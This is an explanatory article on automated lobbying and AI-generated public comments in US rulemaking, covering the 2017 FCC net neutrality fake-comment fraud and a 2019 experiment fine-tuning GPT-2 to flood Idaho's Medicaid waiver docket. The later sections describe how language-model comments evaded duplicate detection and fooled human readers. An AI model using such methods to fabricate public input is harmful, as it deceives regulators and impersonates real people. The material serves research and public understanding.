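# Automated lobbying and AI-generated public comments as a means of organizational influence

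## How governments take comments and lobbying into account

Automated lobbying is the use of software to write the comments on proposed regulations, letters to legislators, briefing papers, and testimony that organizations use to try to influence government. Early programs swapped words in a template. More recent ones are language models, AI systems trained on text that write text on request. The practice is easiest to observe in the United States, where federal agencies must invite written comments from anyone before they adopt most regulations, and the comments go into a public file.

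This procedure is called notice-and-comment rulemaking, and it is based on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Its core is a few lines in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency must let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments", must consider the relevant matter in them, and must publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule.

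### From proposal to final rule

An agency can make rules only under a statute that Congress has passed. Within that authority, it often chooses its own priorities. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new data, an accident, a lawsuit, a presidential directive, and a petition from a company or interest group as reasons an agency may act. At this stage, staff may talk informally with the organizations concerned, so a well-connected organization can shape a draft before the public sees it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews, on the President's behalf, drafts that have large economic effects or raise important policy questions.

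Next the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons, its legal authority and a deadline for comments. The comment period usually runs 30 to 60 days, and 180 or more for complicated rules. Comments go into the docket, the official public file for that rulemaking, which most agencies keep on Regulations.gov. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Act does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to check who they are.

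Staff then have to read the comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, explains in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that courts require an agency to show that it considered and answered every comment that raises a significant issue. This duty depends mostly on the issue rather than the sender, so one answer can cover a thousand letters that raise the same objection, but a serious objection needs an answer even if only one letter raises it.

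After considering the comments, the agency may drop the rule, keep it or change it. It can put smaller changes straight into the final rule if they are a "logical outgrowth" of the original proposal, but major changes may require a second proposal. The final rule includes a preamble responding to the major criticisms. It generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 for major rules, which gives Congress time to pass a resolution voiding it.

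People or firms that the rule harms can then sue. A judge decides only whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons on the record before it, not whether the rule is wise. Comments are a large part of that record, so lawyers write many of them with a future judge in mind. In February 2026, for example, a federal court in Texas threw out the form that companies had to file before large mergers, after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, sued. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust HSR Update*, the older form came back into use and the agencies had to begin a new rulemaking.

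Much government business never goes through notice and comment. The Act exempts internal procedures, interpretative rules, rules for which the agency has good cause to skip the process, and matters relating to public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. The Small Business Administration had voluntarily taken comments on rules in the last category since 1974. It ended that policy on August 31, 2026, and Mondaq's *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice And Comment Procedures* reports similar steps at the Departments of Labor and of Health and Human Services. An organization that depends on federal loans or contracts may therefore have no docket in which to comment on the rules that matter most to it.

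### Information and signals of support

An agency may not base its final rule on the number of comments for or against it, according to the guide from the Office of the Federal Register. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov says that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters, and the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, repeats the point on its site.

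Scholars are a little more divided. ACUS expressly declined to address what weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments. Randolph May, one of its senior fellows, filed a separate statement endorsing a colleague's worry that people mistake rulemaking for a "plebiscite". An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues instead that agencies should take the public views and preferences in mass comments more seriously. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months on how such tools might affect rulemaking, reports that most observers side with May. It notes that the laws governing agency decisions mostly neither call for nor allow consideration of public opinion.

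One of the two things a comment can convey is information: facts, law or argument that bear on the rule. A comment that supplies these is called substantive. Regulated firms often have facts that the agency lacks, such as what compliance would cost, and they have a strong incentive to share the ones that help them. When the merger agencies asked for views on their form in 2026, they received only 55 comments, but some came from state enforcers and from lawyers who fill in the form professionally. One law firm, Dechert, sorted the requirements into those to keep, cut or clarify. The Chamber argued only that, because the court had voided the 2025 form, the older form was the legal baseline and the agencies would have to justify every new requirement from scratch.

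The Chamber's comment was both an argument and a fairly clear hint of the next lawsuit. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, a study of interest groups, examines whether comments work through the information they contain or the costs they threaten. It uses firms' records of suing the same agencies as evidence.

Comments can also signal that many people care about a rule. Organizations supply this signal even though the agency may not count comments, because Congress can void a rule or cut a budget, and reporters like large numbers. After the Forest Service proposed to rescind the Roadless Rule, which limits development on some 58 million acres of public land, more than a million people submitted comments. The Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group, reviewed the roughly 400,000 published comments and found that over 99 percent opposed the proposal. In KUNC's *More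 than a million responses were sent to the government* (2026), a public-radio report, the group's spokeswoman took this to mean that the public "overwhelmingly supports" forest protections. The comments are poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be true, because commenters select themselves and organizations recruit many of them.

The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord used text-matching methods from plagiarism detection to link millions of comments to the campaigns behind them. In *Public Pressure*, he found that public interest organizations mobilize most comments, with a few large advocacy groups dominant among them. He interprets the campaigns as a way for the side with fewer resources to bring more people into a dispute it might lose in private. Far fewer comments came from astroturfing, in which an organization pays for a campaign and makes it look like spontaneous public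 opinion. This result may understate astroturfing, because text matching is most likely to miss sponsors who hide their names and vary their wording. The advocacy group Free Press cited the New York Attorney General's findings on comments paid for by the broadband industry to insist that agencies keep such material separate from real citizens' letters.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

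*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report by Steve Balla, Reeve Bull and colleagues for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), sorts troublesome comments into three types. ACUS based its recommendation on the same types.

Mass comments are comments that arrive in far greater numbers than an agency is used to, such as thousands instead of a few dozen. They often come from a mass comment campaign, in which an organization gets many people to send identical or nearly identical text. The EPA's proposal on which waters federal law protects had drawn 121,798 submissions when comments closed in October 2026. The EPA posted 47 letters to stand in for the campaigns (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*).

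Computer-generated comments are those whose substance comes from software. The Brookings essay used ChatGPT to write several paragraphs against a Department of Labor proposal. The result was comparable to a campaign letter, and one further request turned it into a letter of support.

Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them. The best-known examples are from the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality proceeding, where some of the 22 million comments came from stolen email addresses, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022).

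The types often occur together. One submitter in 2017 was a college student whose software generated false names by the million, as Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems* describes, and his output was large in volume, automated and false in its signatures. They also come apart easily:

- Union members who each send their union's form letter, knowingly and under their own names, produce mass comments and nothing worse.
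- A shop owner who has a chatbot draft her comment and then signs it has filed a computer-generated comment that is neither mass nor false.
- A man who writes one letter by hand and signs it with his neighbor's name has filed a falsely attributed comment, and no computer was involved.

Form letters can make up a small share of even a huge docket. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to label the roughly 51,000 comments posted by early July on the White House budget office's 2026 proposal on federal grants, and grouped near-identical comments in a separate step. Only about 16 percent of the comments belonged to form-letter campaigns.

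The distinction matters because mass comments mostly take up staff time, while a false signature harms the person named and can mislead an agency when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Computer-generated text also raises a legal question, since the Act refers to comments from "interested persons". According to the Brookings paper, this question is less difficult than it looks, because it hardly matters who or what drafted a comment if a person submitted it.

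In their 2022 article, Balla and his colleagues concluded that none of this amounted to a crisis and that they knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to rulemaking. That was reasonable when fake comments were mostly crude statements for or against a proposed rule, which agencies had little reason to rely on anyway. ChatGPT came out later that year. According to the Brookings essay, which shares an author with the earlier report, generative AI "disturbs this equilibrium" because a false comment can now come with what looks like evidence.

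### Direct lobbying and its disclosure

Outside the open comment process, organizations can lobby directly. They or someone they hire contact a legislator, an official or their staff to press for a particular decision, in meetings and calls or by offering draft language. Lobbyists ask legislators for a vote, an amendment or a line in a budget. They try to influence what an agency's rule says, how strictly the agency enforces it, or whether it proposes one at all. A large share of lobbying is directed at agencies. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites an estimate that about half of reported lobbying spending is aimed at how a law is carried out after it passes.

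That spending is visible because of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Lobbying firms and organizations with lobbyists on staff must register with Congress and report every quarter once their lobbying income or spending passes a fairly low threshold. The reports list the client, the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and an estimate of the money involved. A separate filing twice a year covers political contributions. Nobody has to report which officials they met or what they said.

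The Act does not treat a written comment filed in a public proceeding as a lobbying contact, and it largely leaves out the cost of persuading members of the public to write in. An organization could pay for ten thousand letters to a docket and have little or nothing to disclose under it. The Act also defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. Software that drafts the letters seems to fall outside this definition, so only the people who use it could count as lobbyists.

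### Local boards

The federal Act does not bind city councils, county boards or regional authorities. State law usually makes them meet in public and often makes them hold hearings, but when they set general policy, members are largely free to vote a certain way because four hundred residents asked for it. (A board ruling on one applicant's permit acts more like a court and has to stick to the evidence.) Elected members need those residents' votes, and appointed members often hold elected office elsewhere or answer to someone who does. A signal of support therefore has more influence before a local board than in a federal docket. TriplePundit's *It's Not Just Election Suppression* gives an anecdotal example, pointing to recent local resistance to data centers as a sign of what in-person pressure can do.

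### How many comments count as many

Most federal rulemaking dockets receive few comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, an average of about 317 each, but few dockets are near that average. In every year from 2005 to 2020, most proposed rules on the site drew fewer than ten comments, according to the *Supplementary Figures* to Judge-Lord's study. An older count in FiscalNote's *How Regulatory Comments Have Changed From Obama to Trump* put the median at three, both for the last years of the Obama administration and for the start of Trump's first term. Between those periods, the mean rose from 253 to 2,605 because a few proceedings drew enormous numbers of comments.

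Marcum and Paine describe the distribution of comments across dockets as heavy-tailed, and the tail is getting heavier. Published comments averaged about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, and the rise did not come from agencies opening more dockets. Even so, a docket rarely reaches 100,000 comments, and one that does tends to make the news. Organized campaigns are usually much smaller than the famous ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* found that among 1,244 campaigns aimed at the EPA, the median brought in 408 submissions and only two passed 500,000.

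These counts are incomplete. Several agencies that attract heavy comment, most notably the Federal Communications Commission, run their own systems, and published totals leave out comments that an agency received but chose not to post. Despite these gaps, it is safe to say that a few dozen comments is a lot for an ordinary rule and very few for a famous one.

Twenty good comments, rather than millions of letters, might be enough to make an organization the most prominent commenter in most proceedings. Good comments have been expensive because lawyers and economists needed weeks to prepare the legal argument and data. Form letters have been cheap for decades, but they look alike and agencies know how to group them. Language models cut the cost of both by varying the wording of form letters and drafting comments that at least resemble expert submissions.

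Comments may also come from AI-run organizations, which are firms or other bodies in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, even if humans own them or sign for them. The Administrative Procedure Act counts corporations and associations as persons, so an AI-run company could apparently comment on a rule like any other company. It is less clear whether automated lobbying could also keep such a company in business. Three things would have to be true, and each needs its own evidence. The company's letters would have to pass as the views of real people or persuade on their merits, they would have to change what officials decide, and the company's survival would have to depend on that decision.

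## The fabricated comments on net neutrality, 2017

The largest known case of comment fraud concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet service providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and broadband companies in the United States, adopted rules that barred providers from blocking or slowing websites or selling companies faster delivery. The FCC based the rules on Title II of the Communications Act, which let it regulate providers much like telephone companies. Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and made Ajit Pai chairman of the FCC. That May, the agency proposed to take broadband back out of Title II.

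Providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon stood to gain new revenue and lighter supervision from repeal. They said the rules interfered with their business and deterred investment, according to Fortune (2017), while internet companies and digital rights groups wanted to keep them. The industry had already sued to stop the rules and lost, according to Arbel's Associated Press story *New York Attorney General* (2021). Providers had operated under the rules for about two years, so they hardly needed repeal to survive.

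The docket received more than 22 million comments. Net neutrality had drawn nearly four million in 2014, a record at the time. Published totals for 2017 range from 21.7 million to almost 25 million, the figure in a law review article, *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*. The totals differ partly because the FCC's system kept accepting comments after the August 30 deadline.

### The industry campaign

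Planning began before Pai was chairman. A few days before Trump's inauguration, senior broadband executives circulated a plan to overturn the rules, Shepardson reported for Reuters. They already expected the FCC to repeal the rules and proposed a campaign to support the repeal. According to internal documents that the New York Attorney General later obtained, the comments were meant to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover".

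The executives worked through a nonprofit called Broadband for America. Next TV's *Cos. Working for ISP-Backed Group Scammed Net Neutrality Docket* lists AT&T, Comcast, Charter and Cox among its members, along with the main cable, wireless and telecom trade groups. Three of the largest broadband companies supplied most of the money. The public instead saw web pages from other nonprofits, including American Commitment and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, that invited people to comment. Few people did, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Yet the Pew Research Center analysis *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many Inaccuracies and Duplicates* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) found three texts from the Alliance's site in almost 2.4 million submissions.

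The signatures came from lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. Broadband for America's lobbying firm brought in several that use a method called co-registration, in which a website offers visitors a gift card or a sweepstakes entry, asks for their name and address, and shows them extra questions before the prize. One of those questions was supposed to be whether the visitor would sign a comment against the FCC's rules. If the companies had asked it and reported the answers honestly, this would have been an ordinary mass comment campaign, although the signers would probably have cared more about the gift card than about the rules.

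Instead, nearly all of the lead generators made up the answers. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* reports that six were hired. Several copied the details of people who had registered for something else and filed comments in their names. The biggest supplier, the New York company Fluent, provided more than five million signatures. When people complained that they had never signed, Fluent allegedly lied to Broadband for America and fabricated web pages to show where it had supposedly asked them. Other lead generators passed the work to subcontractors, at least one of which had no co-registration sites.

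BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* traced one branch of the campaign in detail in 2019, two years before the Attorney General published her findings. It led from Broadband for America to Ralph Reed, a political strategist who runs the firm Century Strategies. Reed hired Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy whose founder, Shane Cory, uploaded the comments to the FCC. Cory hired LCX Digital, a small advertising company in California, to find people willing to sign.

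LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people. According to the Attorney General's findings, reported in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, none of them had agreed to anything. The company had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. Most of the other 100,000 or so came from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. Sarah Reeves, an Oregon woman who strongly supported net neutrality, found comments against it among Media Bridge's uploads under her own name and that of her mother, who had been dead for more than a year.

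Reed's lawyer said that Century Strategies had told its vendors to verify people's identities and that the vendors had assured the company they did. Media Bridge also denied fraud, and pointed out that it had filed the comments openly with its own contact details. Such denials are hard to disprove when so many companies are involved, because each could cite a promise from the one it had hired.

### Eighteen million fakes at fifty cents or less

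An investigation by the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James, published in May 2021, found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband for America's campaign produced more than 8.5 million of them. Another 9.3 million supported the existing rules, most of them from the college student with the name-generating software, a 19-year-old in California. ITPro attributes all 9.3 million to the student, but Arbel and Axios both say investigators never identified the source of 1.6 million of them.

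| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead generators working for Broadband for America | 8.5 million | Repeal the rules | Mostly real people, without their consent |
| One college student | 7.7 million | Keep the rules | Invented |
| Unidentified | 1.6 million | Keep the rules | Invented, many with foreign addresses |

The industry group spent $4.2 million to generate and submit its comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, so the cost per message was slightly lower if the same money paid for them. Media Bridge told prospective clients in its advertising that a million dollars would probably bring them a million supporters, or about a dollar each. ITPro reports that Broadband for America spent $8.5 million on lobbying against the rules. That figure could include other spending, but it matches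 the number of comments so exactly that it may be an error.

Most of the 50 cents presumably paid for names and the consent that was supposed to come with them. The text cost very little, because a few form letters and one simple program were enough for millions of comments. The student avoided the cost of names by inventing them. A language model would therefore have saved the industry campaign almost no money, but it would have made the comments harder to recognize as fabricated.

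### Finding the copies

Some of the industry's comments looked like the work of individuals. Three weeks before the FCC voted, the data scientist Jeff Kao published *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017), which showed how the sender had disguised these comments.

Kao first removed exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. Many of these still differed from one another by only a few words or a signature, so he compared them by meaning. His software represented each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, with similar vectors for words that people use in similar ways. He averaged the vectors of all the words in a comment to get one vector for the whole comment. Replacing a word with a synonym hardly changes this vector. A clustering algorithm then grouped comments with similar vectors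 and found nearly 150 groups, some with a few dozen comments and others with millions.

The largest group on the repeal side contained 1.3 million comments, almost all with unique wording. When Kao lined them up, he saw that they shared a template, and that a program had filled each slot in it from a short list of interchangeable phrases. He could then write a search pattern that matched the whole group slot by slot.

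In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss examines a sentence from this campaign that has eight slots with three options each, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Two such sentences would give about 43 million, so a short template can produce more than a million comments with hardly any repeats.

The method worked because all 1.3 million comments made the same points in the same order, with substitutions in fixed places, which would not happen if people were writing independently. The program also made mistakes that a person would probably have caught, such as calling Obama's policy "a exploitation of the open Internet". Even so, Kao thought the pattern would be hard to spot when the comments were scattered among 22 million others. Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that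 investigators had caught this scheme because it was relatively crude. A language model can write comments without a fixed template, and readers in Weiss's 2019 experiment could not pick out the comments that one had written.

Even when no language model is involved, clustering can show that many comments share a source but not that they are fabricated, because honest form letters share a source too. Filing times have the same weakness. Hitlin and colleagues found that 475,482 comments arrived in a single second on July 19, nearly all of them variations on a text from a site supporting net neutrality. They reasonably took such bursts as a sign of automation, but the FCC had allowed organizations to upload comments in bulk, so a group that had honestly collected half a million signatures could have produced the same burst.

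Other records showed that the names were false. Bulk uploaders had to use an account that identified them, so BuzzFeed News could link the synonym comments to Cory's email address. Its reporters then checked samples of commenters' email addresses against a public index of data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, 94 percent of the addresses appeared in a single breach, at Modern Business Solutions. No other major uploader had more than 50 percent of its addresses in that breach.

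Media Bridge replied that a high match rate is a sign of real people, since most Americans appear in some stolen database. That could explain the matching email addresses alone, but in a check of 100 random comments, names and street addresses also tended to appear just as they did in the stolen file, including one address with underscores in place of spaces. In addition, 99.9 percent of the roughly 100,000 names from the earlier FCC proceeding reappeared in the new one. It is very unlikely that an advertiser reached almost all of the same people a year later and that they agreed to sign again.

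State legislators used simpler checks to expose other letters that LCX had helped produce. In 2018, the South Carolina House majority leader thought it odd to receive a form letter about a utility merger from a close friend, so he phoned the friend, who had not sent it. A Texas legislator called dozens of people whose names were on letters supporting school vouchers, and none recalled writing them. According to the data for the Texas letters, supporters also signed as often at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon. Checks like these depend on who supposedly sent a letter and when, so better prose would not defeat them. But they take time, and calling senders is much easier for a legislator with a few hundred letters from constituents than for an agency with millions of comments from strangers.

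### Why early counts blamed one side

Before the Attorney General's report, most analysts thought the great majority of fake comments favored repeal. Kao said so in the ABA Journal's *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments*. The strongest evidence was a survey by Startup Policy Lab, which asked a random sample of 450,000 commenters whether they had submitted the comments in their names. Among those who replied, 88 percent of the supposed supporters of repeal said no, compared with 4 percent of the supposed opponents, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People…* (2017).

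The survey and the later count are compatible because the two sides' fake comments used different kinds of names. The lead generators mostly used real people's names, often with working email addresses, and those people could answer a survey and deny having commented. The student's commenters did not exist and so could not respond, which is why his 7.7 million comments barely affected the results.

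Kao's method would have missed them too. BuzzFeed News describes nearly eight million identical one-sentence comments in favor of the rules, all with addresses from a site that generates throwaway email accounts. These were almost certainly the student's. To software that looks for disguised copies, a sentence repeated millions of times looks like a popular form letter, and Kao's first step was to collapse exact duplicates. (Hitlin and colleagues' ranking of the most repeated texts is harder to square with this, since the top entry has only 2.8 million copies.)

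Signs of fraud on the pro-net neutrality side appeared well before 2021. In July 2017, a conservative group alleged that comments supporting net neutrality were faked, as Pressman reported in *Conservative Group Says Pro Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked* (2017). That November, Hitlin and colleagues counted more than eight million comments with disposable email addresses. The FCC said 7.5 million comments in favor of net neutrality were fake, according to Futurism's *FCC Says 7.5 Million Pro-Net Neutrality Comments Were Faked*. The agency was defending its repeal plan at the time, which may be why its critics gave the figure less weight than it deserved.

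Some later accounts also exaggerated the imbalance. Weiss wrote that about 17 million comments supported repeal and that search-and-replace programs had produced the overwhelming majority of the comments in the docket. But Kao, whose analysis Weiss cites, counted about 8.6 million comments for repeal and 1.3 million made by swapping synonyms.

If Kao's count of 8.6 million comments for repeal is about right, nearly all of them were the industry's 8.5 million fakes. The side opposing repeal had slightly more fakes, but it also had most of the roughly four million real comments. This comparison is approximate because the two counts come from different methods, but it fits Kao's reading of a random sample of 1,000 from the fewer than 800,000 comments that belonged to no campaign, in which only three clearly favored repeal.

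The 99.7 percent figure can't be applied to Americans in general, because the sample left out anyone who had signed a form letter, and the television host John Oliver had twice urged his viewers to write in. Kao also disclosed that he had once clerked for Mignon Clyburn, a Democratic commissioner who opposed the repeal. Still, his sample is public, and only three in a thousand comments favored repeal, which leaves little room for bias in how he read them. People who cared enough to write their own comments overwhelmingly opposed the FCC's repeal.

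### Who paid

Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media settled with the Attorney General in 2021 for $4.4 million, of which Fluent paid $3.7 million. Together they had supplied about 5.4 million comments, all or nearly all of them fraudulent. Fluent said the settlement would have "little impact" on how it served clients, since it had already made most of the required changes. In May 2023, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000 in a second round of settlements, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties, lists LCX's share as $400,000. The second round involved over 2.4 million comments, according to IT World Canada's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality*.

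The six companies agreed to pay a total of about $5 million, a little more than Broadband for America had spent. The penalties also covered conduct beyond the net neutrality comments. The first three companies had worked on more than 100 other campaigns to influence officials and had fabricated comments in other rulemakings.

The broadband companies paid no penalty. The Attorney General found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", so she did not find that they had broken New York law. Law&Crime quotes her conclusion that their conduct nonetheless "raises serious concerns". The organizers had seen warning signs, discussed them and carried on, and they had hidden the industry's role from the public. An organization that buys signatures through contractors may therefore be fairly safe from penalties if nobody can show it knew how the contractors got the signatures.

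### Whether the fakes changed the decision

The FCC repealed the rules on December 14, 2017, by three votes to two, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against. There is little reason to think the comments decided any of those votes. Pai had voted against the rules as a commissioner in 2015, and the industry already expected repeal when it planned the campaign. The synonym template used for the fake comments even borrowed phrases that Pai had used since he took office, according to Quartz's *A spambot made over a million anti-net neutrality comments to the FCC*.

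In 2014, during the earlier fight over the same rules, American Commitment worked with Cory to gather nearly 800,000 submissions against net neutrality and claimed a "landslide". The FCC, which then had a Democratic majority, adopted strong rules by three votes to two. In 2017, by contrast, Kao's figures show that well over half of all comments, including fakes, supported the rules, but the FCC repealed them. Party control of the FCC was a better predictor of the outcome both times than the number of comments.

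In January 2018, Pai wrote in letters to senators who had asked for a delay that the FCC does not make policy "merely by tallying the comments" (FCC, 2018). He said false names had not affected the agency's decision, and that the repeal order did not rely on or cite the comments that stated a position without giving reasons. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Clyburn made much the same point in her dissent, objecting that the order did not cite a single consumer comment.

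The FCC did respond to comments that made arguments. In one paragraph of its nearly 200-page order, the agency explained why it rejected an alarm company's proposal to base rules on a section of the law about alarm monitoring. In *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, Handan‐Nader (2022) used a language model to look for relevant information across the whole docket and compared it with what the FCC had cited. Regulators had cited much of that information, even though fakes outnumbered other comments three to one, because they relied on interest groups to supply it, as they long had. She concluded that fake comments did not stop the agency from learning what it needed, but may have distorted its picture of how many people had mobilized on each side.

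The campaign's organizers expected the repeal and wanted political cover for it, and a vote count cannot show whether they got it. Cover might have helped Pai with Congress or the press, and the half million letters to Congress suggest that the organizers had that audience in mind. The Senate voted in May 2018 to void the repeal, but the House never took up the resolution. The House's inaction is hard to attribute to the fake letters, because Republicans controlled the chamber and most of them opposed the net neutrality rules anyway.

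The fakes may have had more effect by discrediting the real comments. With so many false names on both sides, the FCC's majority could treat all the mass comments as unreliable, including those people had written themselves. Kao accused it of using irregularities in the record as an excuse to disregard public opinion. Rosenworcel, the other Democrat, objected to a "corrupt process" in her *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting* (2017). Discrediting the comments would help whichever side already had the votes. The size of this effect is hard to judge because, by Pai's account, the FCC would have ignored the number of comments even if every one had been real.

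The rules changed again after 2017, for reasons that had little to do with the comments. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the part that barred states from making their own rules, which allowed California to enforce a net neutrality law. The court also told the FCC to reconsider the effects on public safety and two narrower matters. In April 2024 a Democratic majority at the FCC restored the federal rules, again by three votes to two. Another appeals court threw them out in January 2025. It held that the Communications Act does not allow the agency to regulate broadband under Title II, and that after a 2024 Supreme Court decision judges no longer had to defer to the FCC's reading of the law.

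## Comments written by a language model on Idaho's Medicaid waiver, 2019

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a senior at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid waiver proposal and filed them on a federal website. They made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the proposal received. Weiss had spent the summer advocating for Medicaid and had seen how much effort went into getting good comments from the public. According to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*, Weiss, who called himself a "very novice coder", wanted federal agencies to understand how easily a program could flood their sites with fake comments.

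### Why the choice of docket mattered

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules, and a state that wants to depart from those rules must ask the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for a waiver. Idaho asked for one so it could require enrollees to report work or similar activity to keep their coverage. CMS took comments on the request from October 3 to November 2.

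CMS has to take public comments on waivers even though a waiver decision is not a rulemaking, and by 2019 those comments had unusual legal force. A federal judge had blocked CMS's approval of similar requirements in Kentucky, Arkansas and New Hampshire. According to Weiss, officials lost these cases partly because they had neglected comments warning that the requirements would defeat Medicaid's purpose. CMS therefore could not safely ignore comments saying that Idahoans would lose coverage, as many of the model's comments did.

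Real commenters had very likely already raised the loss of coverage, and staff could answer all such comments together, so a thousand more would have given them more to read without adding much legal weight. The invented testimony was potentially more harmful. One comment described 35 years as a social worker in Idaho, helping families whose medications had stopped. Another was written as if by a parent with diabetes. An official could have mistaken these accounts for real evidence of how work requirements affect people.

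### Fine-tuning on old comments

Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in more than eight million documents from the internet, and it writes by repeating that prediction. With this training, it could produce passable prose on many subjects but nothing very specific to Medicaid waivers.

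Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller collection of one kind of text, adjusting its parameters so that its output takes on that collection's vocabulary, arguments and tone. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on earlier waivers with similar work requirements in 17 states. He removed duplicates and cut back the stock phrases of advocacy groups so that the model would not simply learn to repeat them. Then he changed the place names to Idaho and Boise, and every governor's name to Brad Little, Idaho's governor.

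The fine-tuned model produced 179,034 distinct comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that seemed coherent and relevant. Some oddities remained in the comments he filed, such as a daughter who loses her job a week after her termination. He thought software could sort the comments by checking for key terms and grammar, but he did not try it. Because he didn't choose a side, the generated comments roughly followed the opinions in the old ones, and the largest share opposed the waiver.

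Weiss estimated that the whole exercise, apart from a later survey, would cost less than $100, or under ten cents a comment. This was well below the broadband industry's cost per comment in 2017, but Weiss did not count his own time, and he did not have to buy names because the only box he had to fill in was for the comment's text.

A fine-tuned model chooses each word from a range of likely ones instead of filling in a template like the one that gave away the synonym-swapping comments of 2017. Two of its comments can make the same objection but differ in length, order and examples, so a search for near-copies finds little to match. Software that groups comments by meaning might still put them together, but it would also include real comments that make the same complaint.

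Weiss did not report searching his comments for duplicates, so the claim that they would escape such a search is inferred from how the model works. Some may not have escaped, because two of the 18 comments he printed to illustrate their arguments open with the same 20-word sentence. The sentence probably came from an advocacy group's letter that he missed when cleaning his data. An analyst who noticed it might well have concluded that two people had used the same form letter.

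### The recognition test

Weiss then tested whether people could tell the model's comments from the others. He recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. To train and screen them, he first had each person sort six comments, including three from the model that he had picked for being obviously incoherent or irrelevant. Of the 198 people who finished the survey, 108 got at least five of the six right, and he counted only their answers. Each of the 108 judged 20 more comments from a random pool of 100, half written by the model and half submitted by others. Only two people earned the extra dollar he offered for getting at least 20 of all 26 right.

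The 108 respondents classified 49.63 percent of the comments correctly, about as well as chance. They judged 69 percent of the model's comments and 67 percent of the real ones to be human. Nobody who saw the model's comment from a supposed "physician and health educator" identified it as machine-written. More than half of those who saw the human-written comment "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL." thought it came from a bot. Typos, capital letters and a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]", probably from a form letter, seem to have led respondents to mistake human comments for a bot's.

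This is good evidence that lay readers could not tell which short, hand-picked comments a bot had written when they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. It is weaker evidence about agencies. The pool excluded comments of 500 characters or more, so it contained no long submissions full of law and data. Agency staff also know the program and see each comment alongside hundreds of others, which might help them, although nobody would have told them to look for a bot. Weiss concluded that human moderators would have "no consistent way" of identifying such comments, but he had not tested any.

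Newer models write far more fluently than GPT-2, so awkward prose is an even less useful clue now, and content may be a better one. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models how proposed federal rules should change and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched. The models criticized the rules broadly, with fewer specifics, citations and arguments from experience than people did. Fine-tuning might remove part of this difference, since Weiss's much weaker model readily produced personal stories after training on comments that contained them.

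### Withdrawal and the agency's response

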